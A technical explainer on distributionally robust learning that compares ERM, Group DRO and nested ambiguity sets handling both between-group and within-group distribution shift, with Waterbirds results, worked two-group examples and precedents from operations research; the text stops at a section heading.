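# Distributionally Robust Learning with Uncertainty Between and Within Groups

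## Two kinds of distribution shift and training for the worst case

Distributionally robust learning, a branch of machine learning and statistics, trains a model to do well under the worst of many plausible data distributions. Ordinary training optimizes for only the distribution that produced the training data. The field exists because the data a model is used on often differ from the data it was trained on. When a population consists of groups, such as the patients of several hospitals, the groups can appear in new proportions, or the data within a group can change. Ordinary training protects against neither change, and Group DRO, the best-known robust method for grouped data, protects only against new proportions.

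### Average loss and the Waterbirds images

Supervised learning starts from n examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), where x is an input, say a photograph, and y is its label. A loss function ℓ(θ; x, y) gives a number, zero or more, for how badly a model with parameters θ does on one example. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) picks the parameters with the smallest average loss over the training data:

min_θ (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

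ERM assumes that future examples will come from the same distribution as the training examples, so a model with a low average loss in training should also have a low average loss on new data. But the average weights each part of the data by its size, so a model can do well on average while failing on a small part.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds to study this failure. They cut birds out of the photographs in an existing collection and pasted each one onto a new background, either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set they put 95 per cent of the waterbirds on water and 95 per cent of the landbirds on land. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning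 with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, give the resulting counts for the 4,795 training images:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

A model that uses only the background classifies 4,555 of these images (95.0 per cent) correctly and gets the other 240 wrong.

Sagawa and colleagues then used ERM to train a ResNet50, a standard image-recognition network, on Waterbirds. On new images its accuracy was 97.3 per cent on average but 60.0 per cent in the group where it did worst. This worst-group accuracy is the main measure in this literature. The average does not reflect it because each group is weighted by its share of the training set. Waterbirds on land make up only 1.2 per cent of that set, so a model could misclassify all of them and lose little more than one percentage point of average accuracy.

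### Groups, and the two ways they can shift

The link between background and label in Waterbirds is a spurious correlation because it holds for most of the training data, but the background does not affect what kind of bird is in the picture. Such correlations can also arise unintentionally. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, cite a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays by relying on markers specific to each hospital. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so the markers predicted the diagnosis without showing anything about the lungs.

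In most of this work, a group is one combination of a label and a spurious attribute. Waterbirds and CelebA have four groups each. CelebA is a set of celebrity portraits on which the task is to tell blond from dark hair, and the spurious attribute is gender. MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, has six groups. The label is whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and the spurious attribute is whether the second sentence contains a negation word such as "never", which the people who wrote the pairs tended to use for contradictions.

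Write P_g for the distribution of the examples in group g, and α_g for the group's share of the training data. The training distribution is then the mixture

P = Σ_g α_g P_g

and each ingredient can change separately. A between-group shift replaces the proportions α with other proportions β and leaves every P_g alone. The Waterbirds test set is an example by design: half of its waterbirds stand on land, against one in twenty in training. A within-group shift changes some P_g. Suppose that the waterbirds on land in the training set are all ducks, grebes and other waterfowl, and that those at use are gulls, puffins and other seabirds. The label, the background and the size of the group can all stay as they were. Only the birds differ.

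The distinction between the two kinds of shift depends on how finely the groups are divided. If seabirds on land and waterfowl on land were separate groups, and both occurred in training, the same change would be a shift in proportions. In practice, the two kinds also occur together. In *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025) give the example of hospitals and regions, where distributions differ between places and drift over time within each place as the population changes. They add that a finite sample differs from its group by chance, which has the same effect on the model as a shift between training and use, even if the group itself doesn't change.

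### Training against a set of distributions

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) replaces the single training distribution with a set 𝒬 of distributions, the ambiguity set, and looks for the model whose worst expected loss over the set is smallest:

min_θ sup_{Q ∈ 𝒬} E_Q[ℓ(θ; x, y)]

Here E_Q is the expectation when examples come from Q, and "sup" is the supremum, which equals the maximum when one exists. The problem can be pictured as a game in which the modeller chooses θ, and then an adversary who knows θ picks the distribution in 𝒬 that gives the highest expected loss. If the distribution at use belongs to 𝒬, the expected loss cannot exceed the value of the game. This guarantee does not cover distributions outside 𝒬. ERM is the special case in which 𝒬 contains only the empirical distribution of the training sample.

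The outcome therefore depends largely on the choice of 𝒬. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Stochastic Optimization* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual choice as a ball containing all distributions within some distance of the training sample. This approach, called single-ball DRO, ignores groups. A large change in group proportions can produce a distribution far from the training data, and a ball wide enough to include it also includes many implausible distributions. Sagawa and colleagues warn that training against these makes a model too pessimistic.

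Group DRO draws the set differently. It holds the group distributions fixed and allows every mixture of them:

𝒬 = { Σ_g β_g P_g : β_g ≥ 0, Σ_g β_g = 1 }

The possible weight vectors β form a simplex, which is a triangle for three groups and a tetrahedron for four. Each corner puts all the weight on one group. The simplex includes weights very far from the training proportions, but they can differ from those proportions only in the few directions that the groups define.

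The adversary's problem now has a simple answer. Let L_g(θ) be the expected loss in group g. The expected loss under a mixture is the same mixture of the group losses, Σ_g β_g L_g(θ), which is linear in β. No group loss exceeds the largest one, and the weights sum to one, so

Σ_g β_g L_g(θ) ≤ max_g L_g(θ)

and the adversary reaches equality by putting all the weight on the worst group. Take four groups with losses 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. Equal weights give 0.45. Any weight that moves from another group to the fourth raises the total, and the total stops rising at 0.9, when the fourth has everything. Group DRO therefore comes down to

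min_θ max_g L_g(θ)

The training proportions α no longer appear, so a group of 56 images counts as much as a group of 3,498. The loss on the worst group is an upper bound on the loss for any mixture of the groups that turns up later. One drawback is that each training example needs a group label, although the model does not need one when it is used. Li and colleagues also object that using the set of all mixtures leaves no way to adjust how cautious the training is, so it can be too conservative when extreme proportions are unlikely.

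An alternative to Group DRO is to give the rare groups larger fixed weights and minimise the weighted average loss. Sagawa and colleagues prove that if the loss is convex in θ, and under mild technical conditions, some fixed weighting has the Group DRO model among its minimisers. But finding that weighting means solving the robust problem first. Without convexity, which neural networks lack, there may be no such weighting. They construct a case with two data points in which the robust solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every choice of weights leads to a model with a worst-case loss of 1.0. In their experiments on Waterbirds, weighting groups by the inverse of their frequency gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.0 per cent, close to the 91.4 of Group DRO tuned with equal care. The gap was larger on MultiNLI, where weighting gave 64.8 per cent, below both Group DRO at 77.7 and ERM at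 66.4.

### Large networks and the need for regularisation

Most earlier work on DRO had used models too simple to fit their training data perfectly. When Sagawa and colleagues applied Group DRO to large neural networks with default settings, it helped much less than its objective seems to imply. Losses are never negative, so if the average training loss is zero, the loss is zero on every example and in every group. A network that fits the whole training set perfectly therefore also minimises the worst-group training loss, and ERM already finds such a network. In these experiments, ERM reached at least 99.9 per cent training accuracy even in the worst group, and the failure appeared only on new data.

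The remedy was regularisation, meaning any restraint that keeps the network from fitting the training set perfectly. They tried two kinds. An ℓ2 penalty adds λ‖θ‖² to the loss and so discourages large parameters; they raised λ from the customary 0.0001 to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. Early stopping ends training after a few passes through the data, here a single pass for the image sets and three for MultiNLI. The worst-group test accuracies that they report, in per cent, are these:

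| Training | Dataset | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings, to convergence | Waterbirds | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| | CelebA | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| | MultiNLI | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong ℓ2 penalty | Waterbirds | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| | CelebA | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| | CelebA | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| | MultiNLI | 66.0 | 77.7 |

On CelebA and MultiNLI, Group DRO with default settings gained almost nothing. The paper says the same of all three datasets, which is too strong, since it gained 17 points on Waterbirds. Regularisation without Group DRO made results worse on the image datasets. A network that cannot fit every example must do badly on some, and errors in a small group raise ERM's average loss the least. With the strong penalty, ERM's training accuracy in the worst Waterbirds group fell to 35.7 per cent, while Group DRO kept it at 97.5. No single form of regularisation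 worked on every dataset. On MultiNLI, a stronger penalty did not help, and the gain came from early stopping.

These results also relied on a validation set, the held-out data used to choose settings such as λ, that was less skewed than the training data. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) lists 133 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds validation set, more than twice as many as in training. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that tuning would be harder and noisier with a validation set as skewed as the training data. Delzer and Bender tested such a case, with 8 training images and 2 validation images in the smallest groups, and concluded that so few examples make the choice of settings unreliable.

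The dependence on regularisation has since reappeared in language models. Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (*STaR-DRO*, 2026) trained four Llama models to label messages between patients and clinicians. On the three smaller models, standard Group DRO lowered the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) for the main labels by an average of 1.91 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning. When they trained a three-billion-parameter model with their own variant of Group DRO, a tenfold increase in weight decay (a close relative of the ℓ2 penalty) reduced the validation loss in all nine groups. This result is consistent with the earlier finding but is a weak test of it, because it covers only one model at two settings.

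### What 56 images can stand for

Group DRO protects against every mixture of the distributions P_g, but these are unknown, so in practice the program minimises the largest average loss over the group samples. The guarantee carries over to new data only if each sample represents its group. Both Jo and colleagues and Konti and colleagues identify this assumption as the weak point of earlier methods, and Jo and colleagues stress that it is most doubtful for minority groups.

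The smallest Waterbirds group, with 56 images, illustrates this doubt. The label "waterbird" covers 17 kinds of bird, from albatross to Pacific loon, so the group averages just over three images per kind. Label errors also matter more in a small group. Jo and colleagues point out that the original dataset labels three landbird species, among them the Western Meadowlark, as waterbirds, and each such image among the 56 would make up nearly 2 per cent of the group. Even with perfect labels, the group's average loss would have sampling error, which shrinks with the square root of the sample size. For equally variable losses, this error is about eight times as large for 56 images as for 3,498. Since the maximum over groups tends to fall on a small group, the objective often depends on the estimate based on the least data.

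Sagawa and colleagues saw this effect on Waterbirds. With the strong penalty, their Group DRO model's accuracy dropped by 15.4 points from training to test in the smallest group and by 1.0 in the largest. They responded by adding C/√n_g to each group's training loss, where n_g is the group's sample size and C is a constant to tune. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6 to 90.5 per cent, while average accuracy fell from 96.6 to 93.7. But the added term is the same for every model θ. It gives small groups more weight without accounting for how a group might differ from its sample. If two models do equally well on the ducks in the training set, the term cannot favour the one that would also recognise a gull. Doing so requires an ambiguity set that includes other distributions for the group itself, and both Jo and colleagues and Konti and colleagues make this extension.

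## The nested ambiguity set

The nested ambiguity set lets the adversary choose the group weights, as in Group DRO, and also replace each group's distribution with a nearby one. It can therefore contain a population with more waterbirds on land than the training data and gulls instead of ducks.

### Definition

Jo and colleagues, who call the set hierarchical, define it as

𝒬 = { Σ_g β_g Q_g : β_g ≥ 0, Σ_g β_g = 1, d₁(β, α) ≤ ρ, and d₂(Q_g, P_g) ≤ ε_g for every g }

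The distance d₁ measures how far the new weights β are from the training proportions α, and the radius ρ limits this distance. Within each group, d₂ measures how far the new distribution Q_g is from the old one, P_g, and the radius ε_g limits that distance. Each group has its own ε_g, so the set can allow large changes in a group of 56 images and small changes in a group of 3,498.

Jo et al. and Konti et al. both use a Wasserstein distance for d₂. The simplest version, Wasserstein-1, is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. Shifting a whole group by 0.3 gives a Wasserstein-1 distance of 0.3, and so does shifting a tenth of the group by 3.

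The two papers centre each ball differently. Jo and colleagues use the group's true distribution P_g, so ε_g must cover only the change between training and use. Konti and colleagues use the group's sample, so ε_g must also cover sampling error. In practice, however, any program has to start from the sample.

*Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Multi-Source Data* (2026) constructs the same set differently. In federated learning, several clients, such as hospitals, train one model without pooling their data. Each client here is a group. For each fixed vector of weights, the paper considers every mixture formed by taking one distribution from each client's ball. The union of these collections over all possible weights is the nested set with no limit on β.

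If the population at deployment has weights within ρ of α, and each of its groups lies within ε_g of the centre of that group's ball, then the population belongs to 𝒬 and the usual DRO guarantee covers it. *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data* (2026) states that, when the weights are unrestricted, the set contains every mixture of the clients' true distributions if each client's ball contains that client's true distribution. If a group falls outside its ball, the guarantee no longer covers populations that include that group.

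### The worst case, group by group

The adversary now has to choose a vector of weights and several whole distributions, which looks much harder than the problem in Group DRO. But the problem splits into one part per group. Define the robust group loss as the largest expected loss that group g can suffer inside its own ball:

R_g(θ) = sup { E_{Q_g}[ℓ(θ; x, y)] : d₂(Q_g, P_g) ≤ ε_g }

Then, for any model θ whose robust group losses are finite,

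sup_{Q ∈ 𝒬} E_Q[ℓ(θ; x, y)] = sup_β Σ_g β_g R_g(θ)

where β on the right ranges over the weights that ρ allows.

To prove this, fix the weights β. The expected loss of a mixture is the mixture of the expected losses, so for any choice of the Q_g

E_Q[ℓ] = Σ_g β_g E_{Q_g}[ℓ]

By definition, E_{Q_g}[ℓ] ≤ R_g(θ). Since β_g ≥ 0, multiplying both sides by β_g and summing over the groups gives E_Q[ℓ] ≤ Σ_g β_g R_g(θ). So the adversary cannot raise the expected loss above the right-hand side.

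The adversary can also get arbitrarily close to this bound. For any δ > 0, each group's ball contains a distribution Q_g with an expected loss of at least R_g(θ) − δ. The adversary can choose all of these at once, because the constraint on Q_g doesn't depend on the other groups or on β. The weights sum to one, so the mixture has an expected loss of at least Σ_g β_g R_g(θ) − δ. Since δ is arbitrary, the two sides are equal for this β, and they remain equal after taking the supremum over β.

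With no limit on the weights, the adversary puts everything on the group with the largest robust loss, exactly as in Group DRO, and training becomes

min_θ max_g R_g(θ)

The proof requires non-negative weights. Jo and colleagues mention that Krueger and colleagues (2021) extend Group DRO to affine combinations, whose weights sum to one but can be negative. If a group's weight were negative, the adversary would minimize that group's loss, so the robust group loss would be the wrong quantity.

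Nothing in the proof requires 𝒬 to be convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of any two of its members. It is convex whenever the allowed weights form a convex set and each group's ball is convex. Take two members, one with weights β_g and distributions Q_g, the other with β′_g and Q′_g, and mix them in the proportions t and 1 − t. Group g then has the weight β″_g = tβ_g + (1 − t)β′_g, which the convex set of weights allows. Its distribution is

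Q″_g = [tβ_g Q_g + (1 − t)β′_g Q′_g] / β″_g

which is a mixture of Q_g and Q′_g and so stays in the ball. (If β″_g is zero, any distribution in the ball will do.) Wasserstein balls are convex. A ball that admits only Gaussian distributions is not, because an even mixture of two different Gaussians is not Gaussian. When the balls are convex and the weights unrestricted, 𝒬 is the convex hull of all the balls together, the smallest convex set that contains them.

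If the loss is convex in θ, the training problem is too, whatever the shape of 𝒬, because every expected loss is then convex in θ and a supremum of convex functions is convex.

Several familiar methods are special cases:

| Weights | Radii within groups | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at α | ε_g = 0, centred on the samples | ERM |
| Unrestricted | ε_g = 0 | Group DRO |
| Only one group, so β = 1 | ε > 0 | Single-ball DRO |
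| Fixed at α | ε_g > 0 | Robust to within-group shifts only |
| Unrestricted | ε_g > 0 | The set that both 2025 papers train against |

### An example with two groups

Suppose each example is a real number x, the model is a real number θ, and the loss is |x − θ|. Group A makes up 90 per cent of the data and sits at 0. Group B makes up 10 per cent and sits at 1.

ERM minimises 0.9|θ| + 0.1|1 − θ|. Moving θ from 0 towards 1 by a small step t raises group A's contribution to the average loss by 0.9t and lowers group B's by only 0.1t, so the ERM solution is θ = 0.

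A single Wasserstein-1 ball of radius ε around the whole training distribution leads to the same model. Moving a point by some distance changes its loss by at most that distance, so the adversary can raise the average loss by at most ε, which it does by pushing every point a distance ε away from θ. The worst-case loss is therefore 0.9|θ| + 0.1|1 − θ| + ε, and the added constant does not affect which θ is best. Even a radius of 0.9, at which the ball contains the distribution with all mass at 1, leaves θ at 0. That ball also contains the distribution in which group A has moved to −1, which the adversary would use against θ = 1. Single-ball DRO agrees with ERM here because the loss rises at the same rate however far away a point is and whatever θ is, but the two do not always agree.

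Group DRO minimises the larger of |θ| and |1 − θ|, which gives θ = 0.5 and a loss of 0.5 for both groups.

In the nested set each group gets its own Wasserstein-1 ball, and by the argument for the single ball each robust group loss is the group's loss plus its radius. With a common radius ε, the problem is to minimise the larger of |θ| + ε and |1 − θ| + ε, and the answer is again 0.5. With a radius of 0.1 for A and 0.5 for B, it is to minimise the larger of |θ| + 0.1 and |1 − θ| + 0.5. Between 0 and 1 these are equal when

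θ + 0.1 = 1 − θ + 0.5

which gives θ = 0.7 and a worst-case loss of 0.8. The model has moved towards group B because B's distribution is less certain.

| Training | θ | Worst-case loss over its own set | Average loss on the training data | Loss on B if B moves to 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Single ball, radius ε | 0 | 0.1 + ε | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Group DRO | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
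| Nested, equal radii ε | 0.5 | 0.5 + ε | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Nested, radii 0.1 and 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.8 |

The nested model with unequal radii does best if group B moves away by 0.5, but it has the highest average loss on the training data.

In this example, a limit on the group weights can change the best model abruptly. Suppose the radii are still 0.1 and 0.5, and the weight on B cannot exceed b. Moving θ towards B raises A's robust loss and lowers B's by the same amount, so it helps only if the adversary can put more than half the weight on B. For b below 0.5, the best model stays at θ = 0, with a worst-case loss of 0.1 + 1.4b. For b above 0.5, it is θ = 0.7, and raising b further changes nothing. Jo and colleagues describe the choice of d₁ as not critical, but all their experiments leave the weights unrestricted, so d₁ has no effect in them.

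In this example, the inner balls only add a constant to each group's loss, as does the C/√n_g adjustment of Sagawa and colleagues. They do more when the sensitivity of the loss to the data depends on the model. If the model predicts y as θx and the loss is |y − θx|, moving x by a distance ε can raise the loss by |θ|ε. A group's ball then penalises models with large |θ|, which a constant cannot do.

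### Other ways to combine several distributions

The simplest way to combine distributions from several sources is to average them. Li and colleagues point out that pooling all the samples is equivalent to averaging the sources' empirical distributions, weighted by sample size. In the example, this average is the training distribution, which has 90 per cent of its mass at 0. The single ball that left θ at 0 was centred on this distribution.

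Group DRO uses the convex hull of the group distributions as its ambiguity set. In the example, no distribution in this hull has mass outside 0 and 1. The nested set puts a ball around each group distribution before taking mixtures.

The nested set and the intersection of the balls both start from one ball per source, but the intersection contains only distributions that are close to every source at once. Li and colleagues use the example of a shop deciding how much of a new coffee product to stock when it has sales data only for similar products. If sales of the new product should resemble those of each existing one, the intersection is a natural choice. It is a poor choice for a population made up of distinct groups. In the example with groups A and B, the distance between the groups is 1, so with radii of 0.1 and 0.5 the intersection is empty. Raising the smaller radius to 0.5 makes it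 non-empty, but it still contains neither group A nor group B on its own, so it cannot protect against a population that consists of group B alone.

The intersection of the balls is always contained in the nested set with the same radii, because a distribution that lies in every ball is a mixture of copies of itself, one for each group, with any weights. The worst-case loss over the intersection is therefore never higher than over the nested set, which is why Li and colleagues describe intersections as a way to reduce pessimism. But they add that choosing the radii requires prior knowledge of how far each source is from the target, and that the computation grows exponentially with the number of sources. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization with Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2024) avoids an empty intersection by computing a central distribution and making each radius large enough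 to reach it. For discrete data, this calculation is efficient if either the number of sources or the dimension of the data is fixed.

That central distribution is a Wasserstein barycentre, the distribution with the smallest weighted average transport cost to all the sources. Lau and Liu (2022), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization with Wasserstein Barycenters*, train against a ball around it. They argue that an ordinary average ignores the geometry of the data. In the example, the average leaves nine tenths of the mass at 0 and one tenth at 1, while the barycentre for squared distances puts all of it at 0.1, where neither group has data. A Wasserstein ball around that barycentre leads to θ = 0.1. Using the barycentre can make sense if the sources are distorted versions of one underlying distribution, but a population of distinct groups may contain nobody near 0.1. Lau and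 Liu also note that barycentres need not be unique. For unsquared distances and equal weights, a point mass anywhere between 0 and 1 is a barycentre of A and B.

Lau and Liu also consider all distributions whose weighted average cost to the sources stays below a limit. They call this set less conservative than the intersection, but observe that it contains the intersection when both use the same radius, so its worst case is then at least as high. The description is fair only if the averaged limit permits a smaller radius, as it does in the example. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and plain distances, the averaged set is non-empty once the radius reaches 0.1, while an intersection of equal balls needs a radius of 0.5.

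Chaouach, Oomen and Boskos (2023), in *Structured Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, consider data with several independent components, such as the separate disturbances that act on each robot in a team. They put a ball around the distribution of each component and form all products of one distribution from each ball. A product describes quantities that occur together in every example, while a mixture describes examples that each come from one group. Chaouach and colleagues note that their set of products is in general not convex.

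### Earlier versions in operations research

Before Jo and colleagues' paper, both parts of the nested ambiguity set had appeared in operations research, the field that studies decisions such as how much stock to order or which power plants to run. The paper presents the set as novel and as a fundamental advance over methods built on Group DRO. Konti and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, shifts between training and test data within groups remain unexplored in Group DRO.

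The outer part is the older one. *Comparing Mixture, Box, and Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026), a study of how to invest against future liabilities, bases its mixture set on work by Zhu and Fukushima (2009). The set contains all mixtures of a given list of distributions, and the study notes that the worst case is always a distribution on the list. Group DRO uses the same ambiguity set and the same reduction to the worst group, which Sagawa and colleagues applied to neural networks ten years after Zhu and Fukushima's work.

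A set from 2023 looks at first like the full nested set. Ning and Ma (2023), in *Data-Driven Bayesian Nonparametric Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use a clustering method that decides for itself how many clusters the data contain. They put a Wasserstein-1 ball around each cluster's sample and form mixtures of distributions from these balls. The weights, however, are fixed at each cluster's share of the data, so the set covers shifts within clusters and leaves out shifts between them. Applied to A and B with radii of 0.1 and 0.5, it gives the worst-case loss

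0.9(|θ| + 0.1) + 0.1(|1 − θ| + 0.5) = 0.9|θ| + 0.1|1 − θ| + 0.14

and the best model is again ERM's θ = 0.

Ning and Ma prove that their set lies between two single balls around the whole sample. The inner ball's radius is the smallest product of a cluster's share and its radius, here 0.05, and the outer ball's is the largest cluster radius, here 0.5. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) uses a ball around the mixture whose radius is the weighted average of the radii, here 0.14. This ball also contains Ning and Ma's set, because moving each group within its own radius moves the mixture by at most that average. The ball is larger than the set because it limits only the average movement across groups. An adversary could leave the other data unchanged and move group B's tenth by 1.4, whereas Ning and Ma's set limits B to 0.5.

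The event-wise ambiguity set in *Robust Stochastic Optimization Made Easy with RSOME* (Chen, Sim and Xiong, 2020) includes both levels. It describes an outcome and the scenario it belongs to. The scenarios' probabilities can vary within a convex set. In each scenario, the outcome must stay in a given region. The outcome's average over an event, which is a collection of scenarios, must also stay within given limits.

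Chen and colleagues show that a Wasserstein ball fits this format. They treat each data point as a scenario with probability 1/S, where S is the number of data points, and add an auxiliary variable that is at least as large as the distance from the data point to the outcome. Limiting the average of this variable limits the average distance that mass travels. Two changes turn this ball into the nested Wasserstein-1 set around the group samples:

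- Make each group an event, and limit the average of the auxiliary variable over group g to ε_g.
- Give every data point in group g the probability β_g/n_g, and let β vary over the allowed weights.

The outcome then follows the distribution Σ_g β_g Q_g, with each Q_g within ε_g of the group's sample. The one small remaining difference is that Chen and colleagues require every scenario to have a positive probability, so a group's weight can get arbitrarily close to zero without reaching it. This does not change the worst-case loss in the limit.

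The examples Chen and colleagues give come close to this construction. One is a mixture set that Hanasusanto and colleagues (2015) used for uncertain demand in the clothing industry. Its weights are fixed, but its components can vary within limits on their averages and spread. Another example groups past data by K-means, a standard clustering method, and estimates each cluster's weight, centre and spread. Chen and colleagues add that these estimates can be given uncertainty sets too, which would let both the weights and the clusters' distributions vary.

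The accompanying software also keeps the two levels separate. RSOME's *Distributionally Robust Vehicle Pre-Allocation* plans where to send taxis across ten regions. A decision tree divides past days into four scenarios according to rainfall, and the program limits the average and variance of demand in each. A single line of code sets each scenario's weight to its share of the data. *Robust Stochastic Optimization with Rare-Event Modeling* (2021) describes event-wise sets as covering uncertainty about both which event occurs and the quantities within an event.

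*Distributionally Robust Recourse Action* (2023) is also a precedent, from machine learning. It studies how to advise people rejected by a classifier on changes that would get them accepted, even if the classifier changes. An extension in its appendix models the classifier's future parameters as a mixture of Gaussians. The mixture weights can move within a φ-divergence ball, which limits how far the ratios of new to old weights can be from one, and each Gaussian can move within its own ball. This ambiguity set has the same two levels, but the uncertain distribution is over classifiers rather than training data.

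So the nested set was not new in 2025. Jo and colleagues cite neither Chen and colleagues nor Ning and Ma. The 2025 papers extend the set to neural networks trained on labelled groups and provide gradient methods for this training. A standard solver can find the exact answer to the programs of Chen and colleagues because they rely on functions with a largely linear structure, which the loss of a deep network does not have.

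### Are independent worst cases too pessimistic?

The adversary in the nested set can move every group to its own worst distribution at the same time, but real shifts are often linked across groups. If all the hospitals in a data set switch to the same new scanner, every group's images change in a similar way, and a change that makes one group harder to predict may make another easier.

The two-group example shows how much this can matter. Let θ = 0.5, give both groups a radius of 0.2, and fix the weights at one half each. An adversary that moves the groups independently pushes A to −0.2 and B to 1.2, for an average loss of 0.7. If both groups must move by the same amount in the same direction, one group's loss rises by as much as the other's falls, so the average stays at 0.5.

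The difference disappears when the weights are unrestricted. The adversary moves both groups 0.2 to the right, puts all the weight on B, and again reaches 0.7. The shift makes A easier, but A no longer has any weight. The same holds in general as long as each group can reach its own worst case through some permitted joint shift. Linking the groups can only shrink the set, so the worst case cannot rise above max_g R_g(θ), and putting full weight on the worst group attains that value. The objection therefore applies when ρ limits the weights, and most strongly when they are fixed, but not to the versions that Jo and colleagues and Konti and colleagues train, which leave the weights free.

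With free weights, pessimism has two other sources. One is that the adversary can put all the weight on the worst group. A finite ρ prevents this, which addresses Li and colleagues' objection that the set of all mixtures gives no control over the degree of caution. But a finite ρ requires some knowledge of future group proportions. Jo and colleagues leave the weights free because this knowledge is usually missing when spurious correlations are the concern.

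The other source is the radius of the group that determines the maximum. As in single-ball DRO, a large ball also includes implausible distributions. In the two-group example, B's radius of 0.5 raises the loss on group A from 0.5 under Group DRO to 0.7. If B does move to 1.5, the nested model reduces the loss on B from 1.0 to 0.8. If B instead moves the same distance towards A, the loss on B is 0.2 under the nested model and zero under Group DRO, so the nested model does worse on both groups.

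One way to shrink the set is to place a single limit on changes in weights and changes within groups combined. *Robust Chance-Constrained Optimization using a Continuous Parameter Space Wasserstein-2 Ambiguity Set* (2026) does this for mixtures of Gaussians. It treats the mixture as a distribution over the Gaussians' means and covariances, and limits how far that distribution can move. Shifting weight between two similar components uses little of the limit, shifting it between very different ones uses much more, and moving a component also counts toward the limit. The paper argues that this gives a tighter set when the data come from a mixture. For Waterbirds, a large change in the share of waterbirds on land would leave less room for a change from ducks to gulls, although both can happen at once.

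## What each distance measure lets the adversary change

Depending on which distance it limits, a radius of 0.5 can let the adversary reweight the training examples, move each of them a short way, or move some of them arbitrarily far. The nested ambiguity set needs two distances, one between vectors of group weights and one between distributions of data within a group. A distance that works well for the weights can be a poor choice for the data.

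### Limits on the group weights

Total variation is the simplest way to stop the adversary from putting all the weight on the worst group. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, define it as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. For group weights, an event is a collection of groups. A total variation limit of ρ = 0.1 therefore means that no group, and no collection of groups, can gain or lose more than ten percentage points. An equivalent formula is

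TV(β, α) = ½ Σ_g |β_g − α_g|

An f-divergence looks at the ratio of each new weight to the old one. It applies a convex function φ, with φ(1) = 0, to these ratios and averages the results:

D(β, α) = Σ_g α_g φ(β_g/α_g)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence uses φ(s) = s log s − s + 1, which simplifies the sum to Σ_g β_g log(β_g/α_g). The Pearson χ² divergence uses φ(s) = (s − 1)². Total variation is also in this family, with φ(s) = ½|s − 1|, but it behaves differently from the other two.

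Take four groups with losses 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, each making up a quarter of the training data:

| Limit on the weights | Adversary's weights | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| No change allowed | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Total variation at most 0.3 | 0, 0.20, 0.25, 0.55 | 0.68 |
| KL at most 0.28 | 0.08, 0.13, 0.21, 0.58 | 0.67 |
| None | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.90 |

Under total variation, the adversary moves 0.3 of the weight from the easiest groups to the hardest. Under KL, it multiplies each weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the group's loss, then rescales the weights. Every group keeps some weight until the radius is large enough for the adversary to put it all on the worst group.

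The two kinds of distance differ most when the groups have very different sizes. The radius that lets the adversary put all the weight on group g is 1 − α_g for total variation, log(1/α_g) for KL and 1/α_g − 1 for χ². In Waterbirds this gives:

| Group that takes all the weight | Total variation | KL | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land (73 per cent of training) | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| Waterbirds on land (1.2 per cent of training) | 0.99 | 4.45 | 84.6 |

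A χ² radius of 0.37 lets the largest group take all the weight, but the smallest can grow only from 1.2 to 7.7 per cent. With a total variation radius of 0.27, the smallest group can reach 28 per cent. So Jo and colleagues' remark that most reasonable distances on the weights behave similarly does not hold for finite radii and very unequal groups.

Which behaviour is better depends on why the weights are uncertain. If they are uncertain only because they are estimated from a finite sample, an f-divergence fits well, because the estimated share of a rare group has a smaller absolute error than that of a common one. Relatedly, Kuhn and colleagues note that if the two arguments of KL are swapped, the ball contains all distributions that pass a standard test of fit to the data. But if the proportions may change between training and use, there is no reason to expect small groups to grow by less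 than large ones.

A Wasserstein distance can limit the weights too, but it needs a price for turning one group into another. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, a method for training language models on human preferences, argue that groups have no natural geometry and set this price to one for every pair of different groups. The result is total variation. Any way of turning α into β can leave at most min(α_g, β_g) of the weight in group g where it is, and all other weight must move at a price of one. The least possible cost is therefore

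1 − Σ_g min(α_g, β_g) = ½ Σ_g |β_g − α_g|

If the groups have an order, as age bands do, the modeller can give less weight to shifts of probability between neighbouring groups than to shifts between distant ones. The distance is then no longer total variation.

### How the limit changes the two-group example

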